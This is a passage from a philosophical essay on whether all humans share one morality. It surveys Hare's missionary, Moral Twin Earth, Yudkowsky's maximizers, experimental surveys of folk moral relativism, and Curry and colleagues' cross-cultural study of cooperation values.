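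The most common way to avoid a counterexample is to deny that the people in it were idealized. The unity claim implies that Anna and Victor will agree after a month of discussion only if a month is enough to idealize them. If they still disagree, the defender can deny that a month was enough and keep the claim. This is fair if he can point to a fact Victor got wrong or an argument Victor never heard. But if his only evidence that Victor needs more time is that Victor hasn't changed his mind, no length of discussion will count as enough while they disagree.

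This happened in an argument on the forum LessWrong. One contributor's popular summary of Yudkowsky's account suggested that ancient Romans accepted slavery because they didn't understand how much slaves suffered. A critic called the convergence claim unsupported and unfalsifiable. He pointed out that Roman soldiers risked being enslaved themselves and that many Romans were freed slaves or descended from them, so they knew what slavery was like and still didn't think it immoral.

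The summary's author granted that knowing about slavery might not be enough, and that the Romans might also have needed to work out that people are equal. The critic replied that this begged the question, because the belief that people are equal is the moral belief the Romans lacked. The author also said that he didn't mind if the claim was unfalsifiable. He saw it as more of a definition, like that of a triangle, which nobody can disprove.

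The critic was right about the second move, since "fully informed" now meant, among other things, sharing our view of equality. But the exchange also weakens his complaint. The author's first suggestion, that Romans who knew how slaves suffer would have condemned slavery, was falsifiable, and the critic produced good evidence against it. The author made the claim unfalsifiable by treating it as a definition, which another defender needn't do. That defender could say in advance which facts he thinks the Romans lacked, perhaps about whether some people are slaves by nature, and look for Romans who knew them.

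### Hard to test

Finding out what Romans would have thought if they had known everything is much harder than finding out how many moths survived. That difficulty doesn't make the claim empty, though some critics conclude that it does. Chalmers mentions the question of whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. No one will ever write out that many digits, since the observable universe doesn't contain that many atoms. Yet if you say "odd" and I say "even", we are using our words the same way and still disagree, and one of us is wrong, though the dispute is pointless.

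The definition of pi settles every digit, whether or not anybody works it out. The comparison with idealized humans holds only if somebody has specified an idealizing procedure that gives one result for each person. Otherwise, there may be no answer to whether Bob's standard matches Sally's, which is a worse problem for a defender than an answer we can't find.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a statement can be true when no evidence for it could ever be available. According to Wright, Michael Dummett originally took realism about a subject such as the distant past to be the view that each statement about it is either true or false, whether or not we can find out. Opponents of this view think we can't make sense of truth beyond all possible evidence. If they are right, a defender of human moral unity can't appeal to a perfect idealization that makes no difference to anything we could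 observe. He would have to explain how less perfect idealizations provide evidence about it, as with the two groups whose disagreement shrinks or levels off.

No amount of agreement would prove that all humans share one morality, because the claim covers every human. Wright points out that careful investigation can mislead us about any unrestricted generalization, since there may be a counterexample among the cases we haven't examined. Observing black ravens can't prove that all ravens are black, for example, though a single white raven would refute it. To have content, the claim about morality needs only some possible finding that would count against it. Whether there is one depends on how the claim's defender defines morality.

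The table applies the three tests to the claim under each of the four definitions. It assumes that "idealized" has been specified without using moral verdicts, except in the last row, where the definition rules this out.

| Definition of morality | What is left without moral words | Can we specify the conditions independently? | What would count as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person: the standard that a person's own idealization yields | Any two idealized people would want the same rules | Yes | One pair of idealized people with different standards |
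| Single-standard: the one standard that every idealized human reaches | There is one set of rules that every idealized person would want | Yes, but we must show that the standard exists before we name it | A lasting split, which would show that the name refers to nothing |
| Overlap: whatever all idealized humans have in common | Everyone would accept what everyone would accept | Yes, and we need to if we want to measure the overlap | Nothing, though the overlap could turn out to be tiny or empty |
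| Filtered: what idealized humans agree on, leaving out those who dissent | Everyone who would agree would agree | No, because dissent is itself the ground for exclusion | Nothing |

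## Thought experiments and studies of speakers

People disagree about right and wrong with neighbours, foreigners and even people long dead, and this looks like evidence for the unity claim. Two people can't disagree unless they are talking about the same thing. So if Anna disagrees with an ancient Roman about slavery, her word "wrong" and his Latin word for it must mean the same. They are then presumably trying to apply one standard, and at least one of them has misapplied it.

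Philosophers have tested this argument with stories about speakers who apply moral words to very different things. More recently, experimenters have asked ordinary people about similar stories.

### The missionary and the scalp collectors

In 1952, the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they have a word for "good". They use it to praise people, as he does, but he praises the meek and gentle, while they praise people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, retell the story, without endorsing its stereotypes, because many later arguments share its form.

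Hare imagined a missionary among islanders who call collecting scalps good. If the meaning of "good" depended on which people and acts a speaker applies it to, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". An islander who says that collecting scalps is good and a missionary who says that it isn't could then both be correct, and they wouldn't be disagreeing. Hare thought that they obviously do disagree. He concluded that they mean the same thing by "good", because both use it mainly to commend, even though they commend different things.

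A. J. Ayer had faced the same difficulty in the case of two men who disagree about whether thrift is a virtue. He accepted the paradoxical conclusion that people never really dispute about questions of value. Few philosophers have followed him, and most think a theory of moral language has to explain such disagreements.

If Hare is right, disagreement shows that people share a meaning, but not that they share a standard. The missionary and the islanders can both use "good" as praise only because its meaning leaves open who deserves the praise. The story doesn't refute the unity claim either, because Hare described actual people, not idealized ones, and an islander might give up collecting scalps after a long talk with the families of the people he killed.

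### Humans and Martians

Since 1991, the American philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have used a story about more reflective speakers to argue against a theory that moral words work like "water". "Water" refers to H2O because H2O shaped how people used the word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ. People there also say "water", but their word refers to XYZ.

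The moral realist Richard Boyd proposed that a moral word likewise refers to whichever natural property regulates our use of it. As Chappell explains in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), if the property of maximizing happiness guides our praise and blame, then "right" refers to that property. But we can imagine a society much like ours in which conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, a principle of duty, guides praise and blame instead. Their word "right" would then refer to a different property.

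Suppose we call a certain lie right because it makes everybody happier, and the people of Moral Twin Earth call it wrong because it breaks a duty. On Boyd's theory, we haven't contradicted them. Horgan and Timmons think this is the wrong result. Two travellers who argue about whether XYZ is water can stop once a chemist explains that they come from planets with different liquids. But if a philosopher explains that we praise acts for making people happier and they praise acts for fulfilling duties, we still seem to disagree with them about whether the lie is right.

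A later version, in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), bears more directly on the unity claim. Horgan and Timmons suppose that all humans would agree on one moral theory if they reflected ideally well, although they add that they "do not for a moment believe this". The theory judges acts by their consequences. Martians have social institutions like ours and would also agree on one theory after ideal reflection, but theirs is a theory of duty. Horgan and Timmons think that if the two species met, learned each other's languages and began to trade, they would translate each other's moral words and debate moral questions together.

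A theory of meaning is called chauvinistic if it ties a word so closely to one group's usage that it denies real disagreements with outsiders. The single-standard definition seems to have this fault. If "morality" means the standard that every idealized human reaches, a Martian who says that a lie is wrong hasn't said anything about morality. The per-person definition has the same problem, because it makes the Martian's "wrong" refer to a different standard from a human's.

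Horgan and Timmons think the same thing probably happens among humans. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible, including on public schools. Putnam thought this view gave far too much weight to property rights, and Nozick thought Putnam's view was paternalistic. Both men were well informed and had spent years working out what their views implied. Horgan and Timmons admit that it is hard to show that either had finished reflecting, but they call it "desperate" to insist that further reflection would lead them to agree.

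The example is some evidence against convergence, because the two men still disagreed despite being unusually well informed and reasoning unusually carefully. But both were professional philosophers with published positions to defend, which may make people slower to change their minds. A defender of human moral unity can reasonably ask for more cases.

### Machines with nothing to argue about

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the paperclip maximizer and the pencil maximizer, which he said do different things without disagreeing. He argued in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that we can't say they disagree about what they *should* make, because "should" always involves some particular criterion. If we remove the criteria of paperclips and pencils, they have nothing left to disagree about.

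Many readers will find both Yudkowsky's verdict and Horgan and Timmons's plausible, possibly because the stories differ in more than the standards involved. The Martians praise, blame and argue, and they use their moral words for the same purposes as we do. The maximizers, as Yudkowsky describes them, do none of this. Perhaps a word counts as a moral word because of what it is used for. In that case, the Martians and humans disagree about morality, but the maximizers don't, because neither of them has a morality.

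Yudkowsky can't accept this explanation. On his account, two speakers with different standards are talking about different things, no matter how similarly they use praise and blame. He would have to say this of the humans and Martians in Horgan and Timmons's story, and he was willing to question the intuition that they really disagree. He told Chappell that moral disagreement appears to exist, and that nobody may treat its existence as beyond doubt before explaining exactly what it is.

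He also warned against concluding that we have nothing to argue about with another person. But one reader commented that he had reached this conclusion several times, after long conversations with people who believed in altruism. His own highest goal was to make himself happy, and both sides agreed that their premises were too different for a sensible moral discussion. They may have given up too soon, but their experience shows that people don't always think they share a standard.

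The argument from disagreement to unity fails whether Yudkowsky or his critics are right. If disagreement requires no common standard, as the story of the Martians suggests, people could argue about morality forever without having one. If disagreement does require a common standard, as Yudkowsky holds, then we can't know that people really disagree until we know that they share one. All we can observe is that they argue. Let A be the fact that people argue about morality, and U the unity claim. If people would argue just as much with different standards as with the same one, then

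P(A | U) = P(A | not U),

and observing A gives us no reason to raise or lower our confidence in U. Evidence about how arguments end would be more useful, because people with the same standard should agree more often once they have the same facts.

### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

*Good on Twin Earth* responds to the Moral Twin Earth argument by proposing that there are moral kinds, just as there are natural kinds such as gold. An alchemist who believed that lead slowly ripens into gold could disagree with a chemist about whether a nugget was gold, because both would be talking about the same metal. On this view, what a moral word applies to doesn't depend on people's beliefs either, so people with wildly different ideas of morality can still disagree.

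If this is correct, we and the people of Moral Twin Earth could be talking about the same subject. A defender of the reply has to explain how the Twin Earth word picks out the same moral kind as ours when a different property guides praise and blame there. Even a successful explanation would show only that people share a subject. Anna and Victor could be talking about the same moral kind, and Victor could still approve of revenge after learning everything and hearing every argument.

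Another reply is to define moral words by the platitudes that everyone accepts, such as "If an action is wrong, all things considered, then you ought not to do it." Humans and Martians both accept this, so on this view they mean the same thing by "wrong". Horgan and Timmons answer that such platitudes have too little content to determine what "wrong" refers to. A person could accept this one whether they approved of every lie or of none.

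Silk (2013), in *Truth Conditions and the Meanings of Ethical Terms*, sees the thin meaning of moral words as a feature of moral language. A utilitarian may think "Torturing babies for fun is wrong" is true because torture reduces overall pleasure, while someone else may think it is true because torturers fail to perfect themselves. Both understand the sentence equally well, so neither theory can be part of its meaning. Silk concludes that we need some moral standard to tell whether a moral sentence is true, but the meaning of the words doesn't determine which one. If he is right, two people can mean exactly the same thing by "wrong" and still use different standards.

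Other critics, including Jorn Sonderholm in 2013, have argued that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. There is some reason for caution, because we have to imagine that the people of Moral Twin Earth would never come round to our view, and we have never known this about anyone. If we half expect them to be persuaded eventually, we may be judging that they disagree with us only because we are treating them as ordinary opponents.

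Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem the Moral Twin Earth story is for moral theories. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes that many philosophers consider any theory the story applies to hopeless. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, thinks Horgan and Timmons's argument fails, although he has other reasons for rejecting the realist theory they attack. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalism, which tries to define moral words in non-moral terms.

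### Is the chili spicy?

Hare, Horgan and Timmons all infer from the fact that two speakers disagree that they mean the same thing by their words. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. They point out that what a person communicates with a sentence can differ from what the sentence literally means. Suppose one student says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another replies, "No, there are two." On a widely held theory, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first student has communicated that there is exactly one proton. The students disagree about this, and the first is mistaken.

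People can also disagree when they use a word with different meanings. In Plunkett and Sundell's example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. After tasting it, they agree about how hot it is, but Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it's not spicy at all. They have different thresholds for "spicy", so both statements may be true. They still disagree about whether to use the word so that it covers this chili. If they agree to call it spicy, Callie will have to stop adding chillies.

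Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word in their preferred way, without talking about the word itself or defining it, and so puts pressure on the other to use it that way too. For example, two politicians might know exactly what a family earns and still argue about whether the family is rich, because how much tax it pays will depend on the answer.

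A verbal dispute can therefore be important. Chalmers's test, in which people stop using the disputed word, would show that the politicians agree about the family's income. They would still disagree about how much tax it should pay, and arguing over "rich" was one way of arguing about that. If the islanders adopted the missionary's use of "good", scalp collectors would lose the honours that go with the word, and fewer of their neighbours might be killed.

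The dispute over whether humans share one morality could matter in the same way. Suppose two people agree that, after full reflection, Anna would still object to eating meat and Bob would still accept it. One says that morality includes only what everyone would accept, and the other says that it includes more. They make the same predictions about Anna and Bob, but if people adopt the narrower definition, they may come to treat Anna's objection as a private preference, which would make it harder for her to change what schools serve for lunch.

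Plunkett and Sundell think this is possible often enough to block any quick argument from disagreement to shared meaning. They don't claim that all moral disputes are of this kind, and many don't seem to fit the analysis. If Bob and Sally use "wrong" for different standards, they might be negotiating over how to use the word. But Bob would probably deny this and say that abortion was wrong before anyone had a word for it. His denial isn't conclusive, because the negotiation can be tacit. Words like "should" raise a deeper difficulty, because the analysis itself relies on "should". Oscar thinks they *should* call the chili spicy. If two people argue over how to use "should", it doesn't help much to say that they disagree about how they should use it.

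At that point, the conflict may be between their plans or desires instead of their beliefs. Plunkett and Sundell count such conflicts of attitude as a kind of disagreement. In one of their examples, a man who once wanted to be an astronaut now wants to be a philosopher, and so in a sense disagrees with his younger self. By that standard, even the maximizers may disagree if they want the same raw materials. Yudkowsky's denial is correct only if disagreement requires incompatible claims about a common subject.

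Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, allows for both senses by comparing two dialogues. In one, a man says that footballers may punch the ball to pass it, and another says that they may not. The first is thinking of Australian football and the second of soccer, so they don't disagree. In the other, a man says that euthanasia is always wrong, because his concept of what is right treats human life as sacrosanct. His opponent says that it is often right, because his own concept gives priority to reducing suffering and respecting autonomy. They too have different concepts, but Robinson thinks they still have "a kind of disagreement". Once someone explains the mix-up, the football fans have nothing left to dispute, but the men arguing about euthanasia still can't both have the law they want.

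### What ordinary people say

Horgan and Timmons compare judgments about meaning with a native speaker's judgments about grammar, which linguists use as evidence about a language. If the comparison is right, we should ask more speakers than a few philosophers. Early surveys suggested that most people think moral questions have one correct answer. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, participants considered a disagreement in which John says it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it and Fred denies this. About 78 per cent held that one of them is right and the other wrong.

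Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that participants judged one side in a moral disagreement to be mistaken because they imagined two people from their own culture. Similarly, Americans who hear two people argue about whether January is a winter month will think one is mistaken, unless they learn that one of them lives in Australia.

In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Participants read that one of their classmates thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. Depending on random assignment, this second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college; a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial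 with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The trend was the same but weaker among 151 students in Singapore, where differences between the three conditions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation, compared with 16 per cent in New York. When 61 students in Charleston judged all three cases, they still gave different answers, so they apparently saw no inconsistency in that. In another study, with 118 students, the answers depended on who judged the act, and it made little difference whether the person who committed it was American or Algerian.

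The students may have been unwilling to call a foreigner mistaken about anything, so the researchers asked 88 students at Duke University about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. When the two disagreed about whether it was wrong to rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, or to break a promise to take a sick child to hospital, participants tended to deny that one of them must be wrong, with an average rating of 3.3. When they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, the average was 5.5.

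A final study, with 90 students, tested whether people took "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". Participants were less inclined to say that someone's belief must be incorrect in the moral cases (average 2.9) than in the factual ones (4.7). But they were more inclined to say that someone lacked a good reason for a moral belief, so they seem to have distinguished truth from reasonableness. Still, 4.7 is not far above the midpoint of the scale, even though the Mamilon in the factual cases believed in Napoleon's helicopter or in pasta trees. Some participants may have read the question very charitably, and if so, their answers about morality are hard to interpret too. Individual ratings also varied widely, typically by about two points from the average.

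### Disagreeing without anyone being mistaken

If people think a Pentar and a classmate can both be right, they might think the two don't really disagree. Khoo and Knobe tested this in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018) with 248 people recruited online. In one version, Sam tells a classmate that Dylan did nothing morally wrong when he stabbed the passer-by. Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In the other versions, members of an Amazonian tribe or extraterrestrials take the place of Sam and his classmate. Some participants rated whether at least one judgment must be incorrect, and others rated whether Jim's "No" was appropriate.

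A second experiment, with 521 people, left out Jim's "No", and some participants were asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, with the New York results for comparison.

| Who thinks the act permissible | New York: one must be wrong | First experiment: one must be incorrect | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | Second experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree |
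|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow student | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People still saw a disagreement between Jim and the extraterrestrial, even though they were much less sure that either was mistaken. In a third experiment, with 299 people, this gap appeared again for the stabbing, where the averages were 5.1 for "No" and 3.7 for incorrectness. When an extraterrestrial said that Napoleon used a helicopter, the averages were 5.6 and 5.2, which were not reliably different. The evidence that the gap grows with cultural distance is weaker, because the statistical test for this narrowly missed significance in the second experiment and missed it by more in the first.

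To explain the result, Khoo and Knobe suggest that a speaker who makes a claim also proposes that everyone in the conversation accept something. Proposals can conflict without anyone being wrong. If Cody says, "Let's get a coffee," and Sally says, "No, let's get a beer," they disagree although neither has said anything false. Jim and the extraterrestrial also make conflicting proposals, so they can disagree even if both of their claims are true.

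These answers don't fully support either side in the argument over Moral Twin Earth. Yudkowsky would expect people to deny that Jim disagrees with a creature that cares mainly about pentagons, but most saw a disagreement. Horgan and Timmons take disagreement to show that the speakers contradict each other, but many participants who saw a disagreement probably didn't think one speaker had to be mistaken. We can't tell how many, because different people answered the two questions.

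The Pentars are also a poor substitute for the people of Moral Twin Earth, since they resemble paperclip maximizers more than a society like ours. For a direct test, researchers would describe a community that praises, blames and teaches its children much as we do, and whose members would keep their moral views after learning all the facts. They would ask participants whether that community and ours mean the same thing by "wrong", whether the two disagree, and whether one must be mistaken. The Pentar stories left out what either judge would think after ideal reflection, so participants' answers aren't evidence of their views on disagreement between idealized people.

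Results also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed a new survey because of doubts that earlier ones measured belief in objective moral truth. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, whereas most of Nichols's had picked one speaker as right. Hopster describes a more general objection from critics of such research. When philosophers say that ordinary people are committed to objective morality, they usually mean what people would accept on reflection, which a quick questionnaire isn't well suited to finding out.

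### Why a survey of meanings can't find a shared standard

Khoo and Knobe say that their results are evidence about moral language even if the participants' answers are false. They imagine researchers studying the English word "here". One person says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second," and someone in another place says, "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second." If participants answer that both could be correct, they show that they understand "here", which refers to different places when different people say it, but neither they nor the researchers have learned anything about the speed of light.

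These surveys can also help show whether "wrong" works more like "here", which depends on who is speaking, or more like "prime number", which doesn't. That affects which definition of morality fits ordinary speech. If people think a Mamilon and a New Yorker can both be right, this counts against the view that the meaning of "wrong" includes a single standard for everyone. The surveys don't show whether the two would still disagree about the stabbing after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments.

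Even unanimous answers wouldn't establish a shared standard. In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that another person in the study had taken the opposite view on a moral question. In the moral cases, participants answered about 70 per cent of the time that the other person was surely mistaken. If Anna and Victor took part, both might choose that answer about revenge. They would then agree that the question has only one correct answer, and each would think the other had got it wrong.

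## Ethnographic records and the choice of what counts as moral

Surveys of speakers show how people use the word "wrong", but to compare people's standards, we have to look at what they praise and condemn. Anthropologists have been recording this for centuries. Their notes on a single village may include rules about theft, greetings, burials, sex and what a widow may eat. To learn from such notes whether humans share one morality, we must first decide which of these rules are moral, and that choice can determine the answer. Humanity will look much more united if we count only rules against unprovoked violence than if we also count rules about what widows may eat.

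### Clapping hands and torturing people

Philippa Foot thought that not just anything can be a moral belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she held that public criteria govern moral words, so a speaker can't decide for himself what they apply to. She denied that we could recognize a community's ban on clapping as a moral system if nobody there thought clapping was harmful, aggressive, treacherous or cowardly. She thought a moral system must aim at removing dangers and securing benefits.

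Hare, by contrast, thought the islanders could use "good" to commend whatever they liked. A teaching handout, *Summary: Philippa Foot on Relativism*, illustrates the disagreement with the words "good-looking" and "pretty". Foot thought another society could find good-looking exactly the faces we don't, but that it makes no sense to suppose the same of "pretty". If "wrong" works like "pretty", a society can differ from us only so far about what is wrong before its word no longer means "wrong".

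If Foot is right, all moralities have something in common by definition. An anthropologist who met people whose only rules were about clapping would have to report that they had no morality, rather than a different one. But this guarantees very little agreement between moralities. The scalp collectors may believe that taking scalps protects their village. Their code would then pass Foot's test and still conflict with the missionary's on killing strangers.

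Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argue for a longer list of guaranteed content. They hold that some substantive moral propositions are true in virtue of the concepts involved, and that any system of moral norms for beings like us must include them. One of their examples is that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. If F is the set of these fixed points, and M₁ and M₂ are any two systems of moral norms for beings like us, then

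F ⊆ M₁ and F ⊆ M₂,

so the two systems share at least F. They may still conflict over abortion, meat and revenge.

It also doesn't follow that every human accepts F. The person we imagined earlier saw nothing wrong with torture, so the standards that everyone shares didn't include a verdict against it. A defender of fixed points can say that this person has no moral system, or that he has failed to see what the concept of wrongness involves, but in either case he still doesn't accept that torture is wrong. People can fail to recognize conceptual truths, just as they can understand what a prime number is and still reject a true theorem about primes.

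Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that the view implies that error theorists like Mackie have failed to grasp a concept, since they reject even the claim that torture is wrong. The objection seems fair. Mackie could follow an argument about torture as well as anyone, whereas someone who insists that his bachelor uncle is married has probably misunderstood "bachelor". If competent speakers can reject the fixed points, then understanding moral words doesn't guarantee agreement even on those.

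### Two senses of "morality"

An anthropologist can describe the morality of ancient Sparta without approving of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, Bernard Gert and Joshua Gert call this the descriptive sense of the word, in which a morality is a code that a society, group or person actually holds. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all moral agents would accept under certain conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* draws a simpler distinction between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is good or bad.

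In the normative sense, there can't be one morality for Spartans and a conflicting one for Athenians, because a code that only Spartans would accept isn't a morality. Like the single-standard definition, this sense leaves open whether any code qualifies as a morality. Ethnography can't refute this definition, since ethnographers record people's moral judgments. In the descriptive sense, Sparta and Athens each have a morality, and we can compare them.

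Switching between the descriptive and normative senses of "morality" causes confusion. If someone points out that the Spartans approved of enslaving their neighbours, a defender of human moral unity might reply that slavery was never part of morality. That may be true in the normative sense, but it doesn't answer a question about the standards the Spartans held.

Neither sense is a complete definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all moral agents might also accept a code of prudence, and this wouldn't make prudence part of morality. Societies also have codes of law and etiquette that we don't call moral, so an anthropologist needs further criteria. Wong's *Morality, Definition of* divides the usual criteria into formal ones, such as applying to everyone or not depending on authority, and material ones, such as concerning benefit and harm. Researchers who use a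 material criterion decide beforehand part of what a people's moral rules are about, while a formal criterion leaves them free to discover it.

### Sixty societies

"Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry told a reporter for an article on the World Economic Forum's website (2019). His evidence came from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse 2019), the most systematic attempt so far to test such a claim against the ethnographic record.

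Curry and colleagues start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They take these problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In some games one player's gain is the other's loss, but in others both can gain. For instance, two stags that want the same territory will both do better if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way than if they fight to the death. According to the theory, this is why people admire both bravery and deference. Curry and colleagues identified seven forms of cooperation and predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as morally good.

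To test this, they used the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. They chose 60 societies that other researchers had selected to represent the world's regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest of them from 1704. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and judged whether it showed approval or disapproval of any of the seven behaviours. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.

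The third coder initially agreed with the other two on 87 per cent of decisions, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Agreement was poor only for fairness, because the third coder counted sharing in general, while the others counted only the division of something in dispute. The coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval or disapproval at all, but never about which of the two it showed. They discussed their differences until they agreed.

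The table gives the results, with examples from the coders' instructions.

| Behaviour | Examples | Passages showing approval | Societies with such a passage, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative; avenging a relative's death | 214 | 47 |
| Helping the group | Joining in group activities; going to war to defend the group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour; seeking revenge for an injury | 151 | 43 |
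| Being brave | Withstanding pain; taking risks to help others | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying those above one in a hierarchy | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Splitting the spoils equally or by effort | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group | 218 | 54 |

Only one of the 962 passages showed disapproval. An ethnographer reported that the Chuuk of Micronesia admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't intimidated by others. Curry and colleagues explain this as a clash between two forms of cooperation, in which admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property. Seven other passages show the Chuuk approving of respect for property, so the exception is weak evidence against the theory. The explanation is more worrying, because anyone could give it for any society that admired thieves.

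### What could have failed

Curry and colleagues began with the claim that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, then searched the ethnographic archive only for cooperative behaviour. Their data therefore can't show whether people also moralize other things.

The evidence could have contradicted the claim that people everywhere approve of these seven behaviours. The coders looked for words such as "right", "duty", "taboo" and "shameful", and could record disapproval as well as approval. John Locke wrote in 1690 that there is scarcely a rule of virtue that some whole society doesn't slight or condemn. If he had been right about these seven, the coders should have found people who despised courage or thought it shameful to care for their parents, but they found none.

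The test was easier to pass than it looks, though. The instructions let coders count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and these phrases already sound like praise in English. An ethnographer among people who scorned physical risks would probably have written that they despised recklessness, and no coder would have recorded this as disapproval of bravery. The archive's description of its "Ethics" heading gives loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtues, and cowardice and flouting kinship obligations as examples of breaches. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the vocabulary of ethnographers and indexers.

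Missing evidence matters too. The average society had passages approving of 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues reasonably say that a missing passage doesn't show a missing value, and they found more values in societies about which the archive holds more. But the strength of the evidence varies greatly between behaviours. Suppose the societies are a random sample. If 5 per cent of all societies disapproved of respecting property, the chance of finding none among 54 would be

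0.95^54 ≈ 0.06.

For dividing disputed resources, with only nine societies, the chance would still be about 0.08 if a quarter of all societies disapproved.

Revenge is the clearest example of a moral disagreement that the categories don't record. Anna and Victor, in our earlier table, disagreed about killing a murderer's brother. The coders' instructions count avenging a relative as helping family and seeking revenge as reciprocating, so Victor's society would score as approving of both helping family and reciprocity. Anna's society would get the same scores if it cared for its sick and repaid its debts, even if it punished revenge killers as murderers. Curry and colleagues cite other data, which show that this difference is common. Of 168 societies with information on the subject, 90 regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate, and 38 of those regarded it as a moral duty.

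Curry and colleagues say they couldn't measure how strongly people hold each value or what they do when values conflict. Their impression was that societies rank the values differently, with family above the group in some and below it in others. This is a serious gap in the case for one shared morality. Two people may both value family and public order but have no shared standard for choosing between them, so one would hide a murderous brother and the other would report him.

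The study also concerns societies, while "everyone everywhere" refers to individuals. In a comment published with it, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who think that kinship has no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers and may face fewer of the relevant problems of cooperation. Even if this is correct, one outlier is enough to refute a claim about everyone. To keep the claim, a defender would have to predict that these people would change their minds if idealized, and ethnographies don't record what people would think under those conditions.

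### Cows, corpses and kidneys

Other critics asked whether cooperation covers the whole of morality. Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about what happens to the dead, and that no culture is morally indifferent to sex. He thought it implausible that people who are outraged at a man who has sex with a pig are objecting to him as a bad cooperator. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the examples of the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they said has led to overgrazing and starvation, and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both parties want. The philosopher David Wong added the Confucian appreciation of rituals for their beauty.

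Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may be about cooperation. Sexual morality could be a form of cooperation about sex, with infidelity as a breach of contract and bestiality as a shameful sign that a man can't attract a mate. Indians who call the cow their mother may protect her as family, or as a symbol of their group. Because people object to unprovoked hitting but approve of punishment and self-defence, Curry and colleagues suggested that cooperation determines when harm is wrong.

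Some of these replies lead to testable predictions. If infidelity is wrong because it breaks a contract, people should object to it less when both partners have agreed to an open marriage. But almost any rule can serve as a badge of membership, so the reply about cows could also explain a taboo on clapping. Curry and colleagues accept that they do not yet know whether the theory can explain all moral phenomena.

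The choice of what counts as moral affects how united humans appear. Curry and colleagues didn't code for chastity, most rules of purity, or duties to gods and ancestors. Societies differ a great deal over food, sex and worship. If we define morality as cooperation and set aside whatever doesn't fit, the comparison leaves out much of this disagreement.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the study to 256 societies, using software to count words in the archive's texts from a dictionary compiled for the seven behaviours. It again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on an unusual sample or on the judgment of three coders. The other doubts remain, because the new study used the same seven categories and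 the same archive, and checked the software's results against the earlier coding. Counting words is also a poor way to find out which duty comes first when two conflict.

### Pyjamas at school

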